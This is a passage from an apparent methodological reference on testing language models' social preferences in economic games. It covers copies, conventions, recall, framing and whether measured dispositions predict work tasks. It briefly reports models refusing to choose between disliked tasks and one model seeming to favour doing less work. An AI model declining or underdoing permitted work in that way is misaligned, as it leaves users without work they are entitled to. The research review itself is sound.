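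A further problem with asking a model to predict its own copy is that the forecast may describe language models in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tested twelve models from six companies, concludes that what models say about their own behaviour is generic. Such a forecast can still explain the model's choice, since people also act on mistaken beliefs, but the tester should not use it as evidence of what the copy will do.

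For open-weight models, researchers can also look for beliefs in the model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes an experiment in which a model played up to 30 rounds against simulated opponents that chose between two options with fixed probabilities. The researchers recorded the model's internal state as it wrote its next move. Because they had set the probabilities, they could compare what they read from the model with the true values.

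### A partner whose behaviour the model knows

The tester can supply the belief instead of measuring it. The tester might explain in the prompt that a random draw will determine the partner's choice, but that the partner will still receive its points as usual. If the draw is equally likely to produce K, M and T, the probabilities cancel out and the model should name the match it values most. A selfish model in the row role should then switch from K to T.

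Varying the odds also shows how strong the preference is. In the table below, the draw produces either K or one other option, and each figure is how likely the other option must be before the model should name it.

| What the model cares about | Names T rather than K above | Names M rather than K above |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 42% | 56% |
| The two players' total | 50% | 43% |
| Its partner's points | 63% | 36% |
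| Its own points, minus half the gap | 50% | 77% |

For example, if the draw produces T with probability $t$, a selfish model averages $7t$ from naming T and $5(1-t)$ from naming K, so it switches to T when $t$ exceeds 5/12. A model concerned with the total and one that mildly dislikes gaps both switch from K to T at 50 per cent, so separating them requires another choice, such as the one between K and M, which does so clearly. A model that cared only about avoiding gaps would never leave K, since K leads either to equal points or to nothing for both.

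This method works only if the model uses the stated odds in choosing. A model that names K at every setting, even when the draw is certain to produce T, may be strictly egalitarian or may be ignoring the odds. Adding an option that pays both players 6 if they match on it would distinguish these explanations, because an egalitarian model has no reason to stay with K when the draw is certain to produce the new option.

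### Copies, strangers and people

Many experimenters change the partner instead, from a copy of the model to another model or a person. If the model names K less often against a person, it may expect people to name K less often, or it may care less about a person's points than about a copy's. To separate these explanations, the tester can use the random draw with fixed odds and change only who receives the partner's points. Any remaining difference in how often the model names K can't come from a different forecast of the partner's choice.

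A copy also introduces a complication that other partners may not. In the prisoner's dilemma near the start of this reference, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 5 against 0. Suppose a model thinks that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability $r$. If it treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, it expects $3r$ from cooperating and $r + 5(1-r)$ from defecting. Cooperation is then better when

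$$r > \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

A completely selfish model might cooperate with its copy because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory rejects it, because choosing to cooperate does not make the copy cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Cooperation between copies could therefore increase as models improve, without any change in how much they care about one another.

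In the 2026 workshop paper *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effect of a partner's identity from that of its expected behaviour. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as they did. When they expected it to, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy, so their apparent loyalty to copies was a response to expected similarity. The models also reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so a tester can't assume that adding it to every prompt makes different models comparable.

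Kundu and colleagues told nine models playing a prisoner's dilemma that the other agent's decision-making was anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent similar to their own, in steps of ten points. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, and it never cooperated above that level of similarity.

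Those switching points are roughly what selfish reasoning would produce. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. If "80 per cent similar" means making the same choice 80 per cent of the time, cooperation yields more points on average when similarity exceeds 75 per cent. If it means that the partner copies the model 80 per cent of the time and otherwise defects, the threshold is 50 per cent. The models' written reasoning was also mostly about their own points and seldom about the total, although the prompt had told them to maximise their own points.

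However, mentioning similarity can affect models for reasons largely unrelated to forecasting. Three of the models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues later told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Telling a model that its partner will reach the same conclusion could similarly act as a hint to cooperate. A control that mentions an irrelevant similarity would strengthen Za and colleagues' conclusion.

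Another way to remove the effect of similarity is to fix the copy's move in advance. The essay *Cooperation without kindness or strategy* describes a player who learns that their perfect clone has already cooperated. With the payoffs above, defecting would then give the player 5 points and cooperating 3. A model that still cooperated might care about the clone's points, but it might also think it should not treat the two choices as separate because a single calculation produces both. Replacing the clone's decision with a random draw rules out the second explanation.

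A partner's identity may still affect play in ways that a description of the partner does not capture. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models have internal representations that distinguish their own messages from others'. In all seven cases where the researchers edited these representations, the model took a different role in a game that doesn't require players to identify who wrote a message. If players can exchange messages, a tester should have a third model paraphrase them, so that the partner's writing style doesn't reveal whether the partner is a copy of the model being tested.

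### Choosing for both players

The need for a forecast disappears altogether if the model chooses for both players. The tester offers the three matches, and whichever one the model picks determines what both players get. A model that names K in the ordinary game but picks T for both was probably naming K because it expected its partner to. (A player that uses team reasoning already asks what the pair should do, so its answers might hardly change.)

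In a symmetric game, playing an exact copy can come close to the same thing. Kundu and colleagues prove that players who are certain the others will switch strategies with them should all adopt the shared strategy with the highest payoff, which in the stag hunt is stag. The result does not apply to the three-option game, because two copies in different roles have different payoffs and see different prompts.

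Giving the model control over both payoffs may also change which norms it applies. People who would take the larger share in a contest may feel obliged to be fair when they divide money for others. The tester can reduce this effect by keeping the model in the role of a player and using a coin toss to pick which player chooses.

Here is what three models that all name K as row player would do in the two tests that remove the need for a forecast:

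| Why the model names K | Partner's draw gives K, M and T equal odds | Model chooses for both |
|---|---|---|
| It is selfish and expects its partner to name K | T | T |
| It values equality | K | K |
| It has learned to take the equal split | K | K |

Both tests expose a choice that rests on a belief, but neither distinguishes a preference for equality from a learned rule.

### Conventions that form without a leader

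Learned patterns can come from training or form while models interact. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game to study how they form during interaction. In each group of 24 copies of a model, randomly paired copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five interactions, but nothing in the prompt revealed that it belonged to a group. The experimenters shuffled the list for every player in every round.

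The groups converged on a single letter without central direction. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds, with as many pairings per round as there were agents. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, statistically indistinguishable from chance. But its groups leaned towards M, and the experimenters found that this began at the third move. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went on to choose M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

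The agents did have a bias, but it appeared only in situations that a test of first moves never creates. A tester who finds no preference between two labels in one-shot play may still find one in repeated play.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended this to four models and eleven pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each model was to pick either word after every possible history, and ran thousands of simulations from those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen an individual leaning, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents from all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair, the share of GPT-4o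 groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the groups grew. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the recorded probabilities to study how a group's network affects consensus.

A group's final choice is therefore poor evidence of what its members prefer. It also does not reflect a preference over outcomes, because every match has the same payoff.

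### Did the models just recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have reproduced what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code drops alternatives after a match, which makes further matches on the same word more likely.

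In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is a standard part of naming games and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often. On the main objection, they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. Advice for two players would not produce agreement in a group, because different pairs would lock in different names. They also point to three results that they think recall cannot explain:

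- Committed minorities, agents that always used the rival name, could overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name.
- Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker name with no such minority present.
- The favoured names differed between models.

Convergence alone is weak evidence about recall. If agents repeat a name after a match and both switch after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 agents nearly always did at first, a Q player and an M player who meet simply swap names. The number using each name never changes, so the group never settles on one. Agreement requires another rule, such as choosing the name seen most often in recent rounds. But that rule is common sense, and a model could easily have learned it from text.

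The minority result is also weaker than the reply suggests. If agents follow the same rule and switch after a mismatch, a single agent that never switches would eventually convert everybody, because each mismatch with it converts another agent and mismatches between the others cancel out. The reversals rule out a model that repeats the winning name whatever happens, but not one that applies a simple rule from its training data.

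The other two results are harder to attribute to recall. No published account of coordination games recommends M over Q, and abandoning a name that has succeeded in every remembered round contradicts the advice the models gave. The reply is therefore convincing about which names win, but Barrie and Törnberg are right that convergence alone doesn't show the models invented anything.

A decisive test would use rules under which recalled advice fails. For example, a match could earn points only if the player used a different name in the previous round. A model that had memorised "repeat what worked" would miss out on points, while one that followed the payoffs would change names every time. The most direct evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with texts about coordination games and one without. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without strict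 control of the training data, although they think examining models' internal activity might help.

Riedl tests whether agents respond to one another. One of his controls shifts each agent's sequence of choices in time relative to the others' but keeps the sequence itself intact. If the agents still appear just as well coordinated, the coordination came from their separate habits. This control would be less useful in a naming game where agents nearly always settle on M, because agents from unrelated groups would also match.

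### Checks for recall

The easiest check is to change the payoffs to unfamiliar numbers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* drew payoffs at random between 0 and 10, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the table, but the type of game may still be recognisable.

A second check is to retell the game as a different story. For example, the stag hunt could become two firms that must each decide whether to adopt a new file format. If the model's choices change although the payoffs do not, it was responding to the story. Unchanged choices are less informative because the model may still recognise the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a new story is unlikely to prevent this.

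Invented labels remove the associations of familiar words and letters. In some runs, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with strings of six random characters. They used only sets of strings that the model picked almost equally often in its first choices. They also reworded the prompt in two ways. Groups still favoured particular names in every variation, so the bias does not depend on the letters Q and M or on one prompt.

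The strongest check keeps the familiar story but makes its well-known answer wrong, as Bin Tareaf did with the ultimatum game. The tester should make it wrong for every disposition under test, since otherwise a generous model might look as if it were reciting. These payoffs do that for a stag hunt:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Model hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
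| **Model hunts hare** | 3, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the partner does, hunting hare gives both the model and its partner more points, and so a larger total. Only a model that wanted equal payoffs and expected its partner to hunt stag would have a reason to hunt stag. A model that often hunts stag here is probably recalling the usual story, in which stag is the recommended choice, or misreading the table. Asking it to state the payoffs for each combination of choices would help show which.

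A model that passes such a check may still sometimes rely on recall. It may follow the payoffs when they clearly favour one option but give a familiar answer when they leave the choice open, as in every game with several equilibria.

### When every test gives the same answer

Suppose a model picks the equal split in the ordinary game, when the other player's move is drawn at random, when it chooses for both players, and under new payoffs, stories and labels. Its choice does not depend on predicting the other player's move, so it is not following a convention in the sense of doing what it expects others to do. But it may have learned from millions of examples that the equal split is the proper answer. If that rule and a preference for equality lead to the same choice in every test, further runs cannot show which one explains the model's behavior.

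In the limited sense of preference used here, such a model does prefer equality. People also learn much of what they value from others. But we still don't know why the model picks the equal split, and this matters in cases where the two explanations predict different choices. A rule learned from examples of two people sharing money might not apply to a model dividing computing time among fifty programs, whereas a general concern for equality would.

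## Checking whether the measured dispositions are stable and predict behaviour elsewhere

A tester can look for cases where a learned rule and a general concern for equality come apart by moving away from the original test in steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. the same item again;
2. the same game in other wordings;
3. other games that should reveal the same disposition;
4. other ways of eliciting the preference;
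5. later versions of the model;
6. real tasks.

### The same item again

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six group games, 50 times each in the basic version. When they resampled the results, the estimates improved little after about 20 runs. Most models should pass this check, so passing it is weak evidence that a model's dispositions are stable.

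Software faults can also produce very repeatable results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier release of its own benchmark, in which the program that read the replies recorded default moves as if the models had chosen them. That release also reported that changing the framing made play collapse, but an analysis error had silently entered a zero. Such faults are especially likely to affect reasoning models, which can use up their token allowance before they answer. The tester should keep every raw reply and report how many contained a valid choice.

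### Other wordings and other frames

Kumar and colleagues also rewrote their prompts in a more conversational style. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is selfish equilibrium play, the rewording changed the average across all models and games by only 0.007. Large shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, so a tester who wants to describe one model needs that model's own figure.

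Bigger changes in presentation can have much larger effects. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models divide a pot of money in a variant of the dictator game. If the recipient rejected the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so a selfish model should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

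To measure aversion to inequality, the researchers assumed that a model values offering a share $p$ at

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is its dislike of being ahead and $\beta$ its dislike of being behind. Below an equal split, each extra point offered costs the model one point and narrows the gap by two, so the model gains from offering more only if $\alpha$ is above one half. The estimates were about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with about 0.42 for people. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. However, any model that usually offers half will get an estimate above 0.5, even if it does so out of habit.

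The models' explanations also suggest that some of them were reasoning about a different game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, and Gemma 3 counted on the other player taking something rather than nothing. Both arguments suit the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, but not this game, where the model would have received everything if its offer had been rejected.

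The researchers also varied the model's role. These are the average offers implied by their regression when the prompt did not ask for a rationale:

| Role | OLMo 2 | Phi 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises Player A | 53% | 52% | 1% | 6% |
| Plays as itself | 51% | 54% | 16% | 29% |
| Plays the part of Player A | 54% | 45% | 44% | 51% |

OLMo 2 offers about half in every role. Mistral Small 3.2 looks much less generous than Phi 4 as an adviser but slightly more generous when playing Player A, so the ranking of the two models depends on the role. The low figures for advisers don't necessarily show selfishness, since an adviser might reasonably think its job is to make money for its client.

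Retelling the game as a currency trade also moved offers towards zero. The task was now to set the discount a trader should offer an institutional buyer, and both Llama 4 models set it at zero. The trader's payoffs match those in the original game, but the recipient is different. A person who would share a windfall with a stranger might well refuse a bank a discount, so this result limits where the models' apparent generosity applies but doesn't show that the generosity was never real.

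Cook and colleagues also shifted the models' offers using control vectors. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called for rational optimisation or fairness, and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of that difference while the model answered moved its offers towards nothing or towards half, depending on the sign. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers. The vectors were built from the currency prompts but also worked in the ordinary dictator game. This suggests that the models have some internal distinction between self-interest and fairness that is common to both versions, although they may not normally rely on it.

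Describing a fictional person for the model to imitate was less effective. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6 per cent for any other model.

A disposition that changes with framing is still worth measuring if it changes predictably. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that, in shopping choices, every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, and the average model was more than twice as likely. The size of the effect varied between cues, but the cue usually predicted its direction, and people's choices shift in the same way.

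The tester should therefore report results for each frame separately and give most weight to the frame that most resembles the model's intended job. For a financial adviser built on Mistral Small 3.2, the relevant figure in the table is 6 per cent. The average over the three roles is about 29 per cent, which is close to the model's result only when it plays as itself.

### Other games for the same disposition

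A model that favours equality should favour it in more than one game. Suppose it names K in both roles of the three-option game, where K gives both players 5. The tester can then offer it a payoff tie between (400, 400) and (750, 400), where its own payoff is 400 either way. If it chooses (400, 400), the evidence that it favours equality gets stronger. If it chooses (750, 400), equality no longer explains both choices, but concern for the worse-off player might. K gives that player the most in the first game, and in the second the worse-off player gets 400 either way, so the model can help the other player without lowering that amount.

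It also helps to include a game in which the same disposition calls for the opposite kind of answer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, some small models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, looked cooperative in a coordination game, where they chose almost the highest possible effort, but selfish in another game, where they took nearly as much as they could from a shared pool. In a third game, they tended to contribute about nine tokens per round when one from each player would have been enough. A habit of naming large numbers would explain all three results.

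Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) carried out this check more formally in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Three open-weight models played three social dilemmas, with and without personas, against a scripted partner. The prompt included the partner's rule, which left little uncertainty about the partner's moves. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. They also allowed for limited planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the last move.

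Estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas. Ten of these tasks were established, including the equality equivalence test, and the researchers designed the other five. This result weakens the case for measuring a disposition with a few payoff ties and using it to forecast behaviour in richer games. The transfer between dilemmas may reflect shared habits, such as repeating moves, as well as stable preferences.

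### Other ways of eliciting a preference

The format of the answer can change how strong a preference seems. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on choices between pairs drawn from twelve tasks, either in free text or in a forced-choice format. The post converts the choices into ratings, with doing nothing fixed at zero. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but its size often differed substantially. In free text, the models frequently refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

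The models also chose between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating rose with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, as it should if the ratings measure something stable. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This could be an inconsistency, or the model may favour less work.

Another LessWrong experiment compared choices with prices. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose between a safer bet with a modest prize and a riskier one with a large prize. In separate conversations, they set a selling price for each bet.

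The write-up's opening example wrongly describes two sales leads as having equal expected values. One has an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job, for an expected value of $240, and the other has a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job, for an expected value of $280. The second job would have to pay $1,200 to make them equal. A model that chooses the first lead but prices the second higher is still inconsistent, but its pricing ranks the leads correctly by expected value.

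Write $c$ for the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer bet and $v$ for the probability that it prices the safer bet higher, with ties split evenly. The rate of disagreement is then

$$c(1-v) + (1-c)v.$$

The average rate was 48.4 per cent at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at their highest. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because if an indifferent model chose and priced at random, its choices would conflict with its prices half the time.

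At the lowest settings, models chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in 9.5 per cent. Random answers would make these two kinds of disagreement equally common. The difference between the two rates is $c - v$, so models chose the safer bet 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest settings, this gap was still 20 points. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

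The models were seldom inconsistent when one bet was clearly better, so they could evidently compare bets. The stag hunt also offers a safer option and a riskier one, and a model that hunts hare might still put a higher price on the chance to hunt stag. A tester who calls that model cautious should therefore say that the evidence comes from its choices. The set of options can also affect the result, as when adding an irrelevant third portfolio changed the models' choices between the other two.

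### Later versions of the model

Mistral Small 3.2 is an update of Mistral Small 3.1 and is the same size, but the average offer in the dictator game when the model played as itself rose from 16 per cent in 3.1 to 29 per cent in 3.2. Affonso also found that cooperation shifted between model generations. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports that successive versions did not move steadily in one direction, so a trend over two versions does not reliably predict the third.

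An evaluator should therefore record the exact model version and rerun the same items whenever it changes. Waiting can make a comparison impossible because models can become unavailable, as two of the seven in that audit have. The evaluator should also keep some items unpublished, because a later model may have trained on the published ones.

### Whether preferred outcomes raise effort

A model may choose an outcome when asked and still do nothing extra to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven non-frontier models. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Their choices were coherent, and rankings fitted to some choices predicted 94 per cent of the rest.

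The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. That outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the prompts. An even split would mean that entries written for top-third outcomes won 50 per cent of the time.

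| Comparison | First version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, and the judges could detect the improvement, but a preferred outcome made no reliable difference, and neither did larger gaps in the ranking. The 95 per cent interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with at most a small effect.

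Most of the less preferred outcomes were still good, such as saving lives, so a conscientious model might have tried equally hard for all of them. But the models also did no better when competing for preferred outcomes than when no outcome was stated, which makes that explanation less convincing. The results for harmful outcomes show that the models took some account of what winning would lead to.

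According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A preference measured through choices may therefore predict other choices better than it predicts effort. If a model takes (750, 400) over (400, 400), we have some reason to expect it to recommend generous options, but little reason to expect it to work better when its partner stands to gain.

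### From six games to science projects

Economists have long worried about whether laboratory games predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) raises the same concern. Kumar and colleagues tested this directly by giving the 41 models both games and work tasks.

The game most relevant to equilibrium selection is a minimum-effort game like the one Van Huyck and colleagues ran. In this version, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Any common effort is an equilibrium, but each player earns 10 points if everyone chooses 10 and nothing if everyone chooses 0.

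People usually drift towards low effort in such games, but 64 per cent of the models' play was near the best outcome. This may reflect trust, the statement in the prompt that everyone choosing 10 was best, or the small models' habit of naming large numbers.

The same models then worked in teams on simulated science projects. Four teams, working in sequence from one shared budget, prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The projects covered ecology, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and resource mapping, and used artificial data with known answers. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

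The next table shows how the scores differ for a model that is one standard deviation higher on a game measure, with the other measures, model size and benchmark results held constant.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the minimum-effort game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Amount withdrawn for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
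| Amount taken when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution towards averting a disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contribution to the group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

*The 95 per cent interval includes zero.

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that models which coordinate well produce better reports on all three outcomes. Models that chose higher effort wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but lower in quality and less complete. If the three scores are weighted equally, the low-effort models did better overall. Larger contributions to the group's fund, perhaps the clearest sign of cooperation, were associated with lower accuracy and completeness.

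The coefficients in the two rows about the shared pool are also unreliable when read separately. For quality, they are +0.651 and −0.520, which are very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures come from nearly the same game, so models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other, and the regression can't reliably separate their effects. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have a predicted quality only 0.13 higher.

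Team production is also difficult to interpret because a higher average withdrawal can be better or worse for the group. Players withdraw from a shared pool to improve their own work, and every team must reach a minimum standard for anyone to earn the reward. Withdrawing too little ruins the project, but withdrawing too much wastes resources. The game has one equilibrium where everyone withdraws 6 and succeeds, and another where everyone withdraws nothing and fails. In their conclusion, Kumar and colleagues describe high scorers as withdrawing from joint work, although in this game players contribute to joint work by withdrawing.

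Even a clear pattern would show only an association, because something else about a model could affect both its play and its reports. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and control for three benchmarks, size and whether the model is a reasoning variant. But they then have to separate the effects of eleven characteristics using only 41 models from twelve families. The thousands of projects don't solve this, because each model has the same game scores in all of its projects. The regression also has no term for other differences between models, so it treats reports by the same model as more independent than they are, and the published intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

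One of the three results for effort, the one for completeness, also depends on the method. In the main analysis, the science scores could influence the estimates of the game dispositions. When the researchers estimated the dispositions from the games alone, the coefficient for completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval included zero. The coefficient for accuracy barely changed, at +0.017. But a second judge's scores, from a Google model, correlated least with the first judge's on accuracy, at 0.59, compared with 0.88 for quality.

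One comparison in the study comes closer to an experiment. Prompting the same models to think about what others were thinking moved their play slightly towards the group's best outcome. In the science projects, the same prompting raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. In a stronger test, a researcher could use control vectors to raise or lower a single model's effort in the game and see whether its reports changed too. This would rule out differences between models as the explanation.

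Screening models with these games would save time if it worked, since all six together took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for a single project. For now, a high effort score is not a good reason to choose one model over another for a team.

### What an evaluator may claim

Each check permits a somewhat broader claim. Suppose the original finding is that a model favours equal payoffs.

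| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | "On this prompt, this version usually picks the equal split." |
| Several wordings, orders and label sets | "In this game, this version favours the equal split." |
| Several roles and stories | "It does so when it plays for itself, but not when it advises." |
| Successful predictions in new games | "This version tends to favour equal payoffs in games of this kind." |
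| Agreement between choices, prices and ratings | "The tendency does not depend on how we ask." |
| The same result in later versions | "This model tends to favour equal payoffs." |
| Successful predictions in real tasks | "Expect this tendency in work of this kind." |

The evaluator should make the predictions before running the new games and compare them with a simple alternative, such as that the model will always take the first option or the largest number. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to support the measured disposition.

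The number of games also limits the claim. If "tends to" means more often than not, the same result in three games is too little evidence, because a disposition that shows up in only half of such games would show up in all three one time in eight. With five games, the chance falls to one in 32. This assumes that the evaluator drew the games at random from those the claim covers, and five versions of the dictator game would not count as five games. The same arithmetic applies to model versions. Few evaluators will have five versions to test, so most will have to name the ones they tested instead of making a claim about the model in general.

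The last row does not depend on all the others. A measure taken from one version of a model in one frame can still be useful if it predicts what that version does in the job it will have. The evaluator can then recommend the measure for that job without claiming to know what the model prefers.
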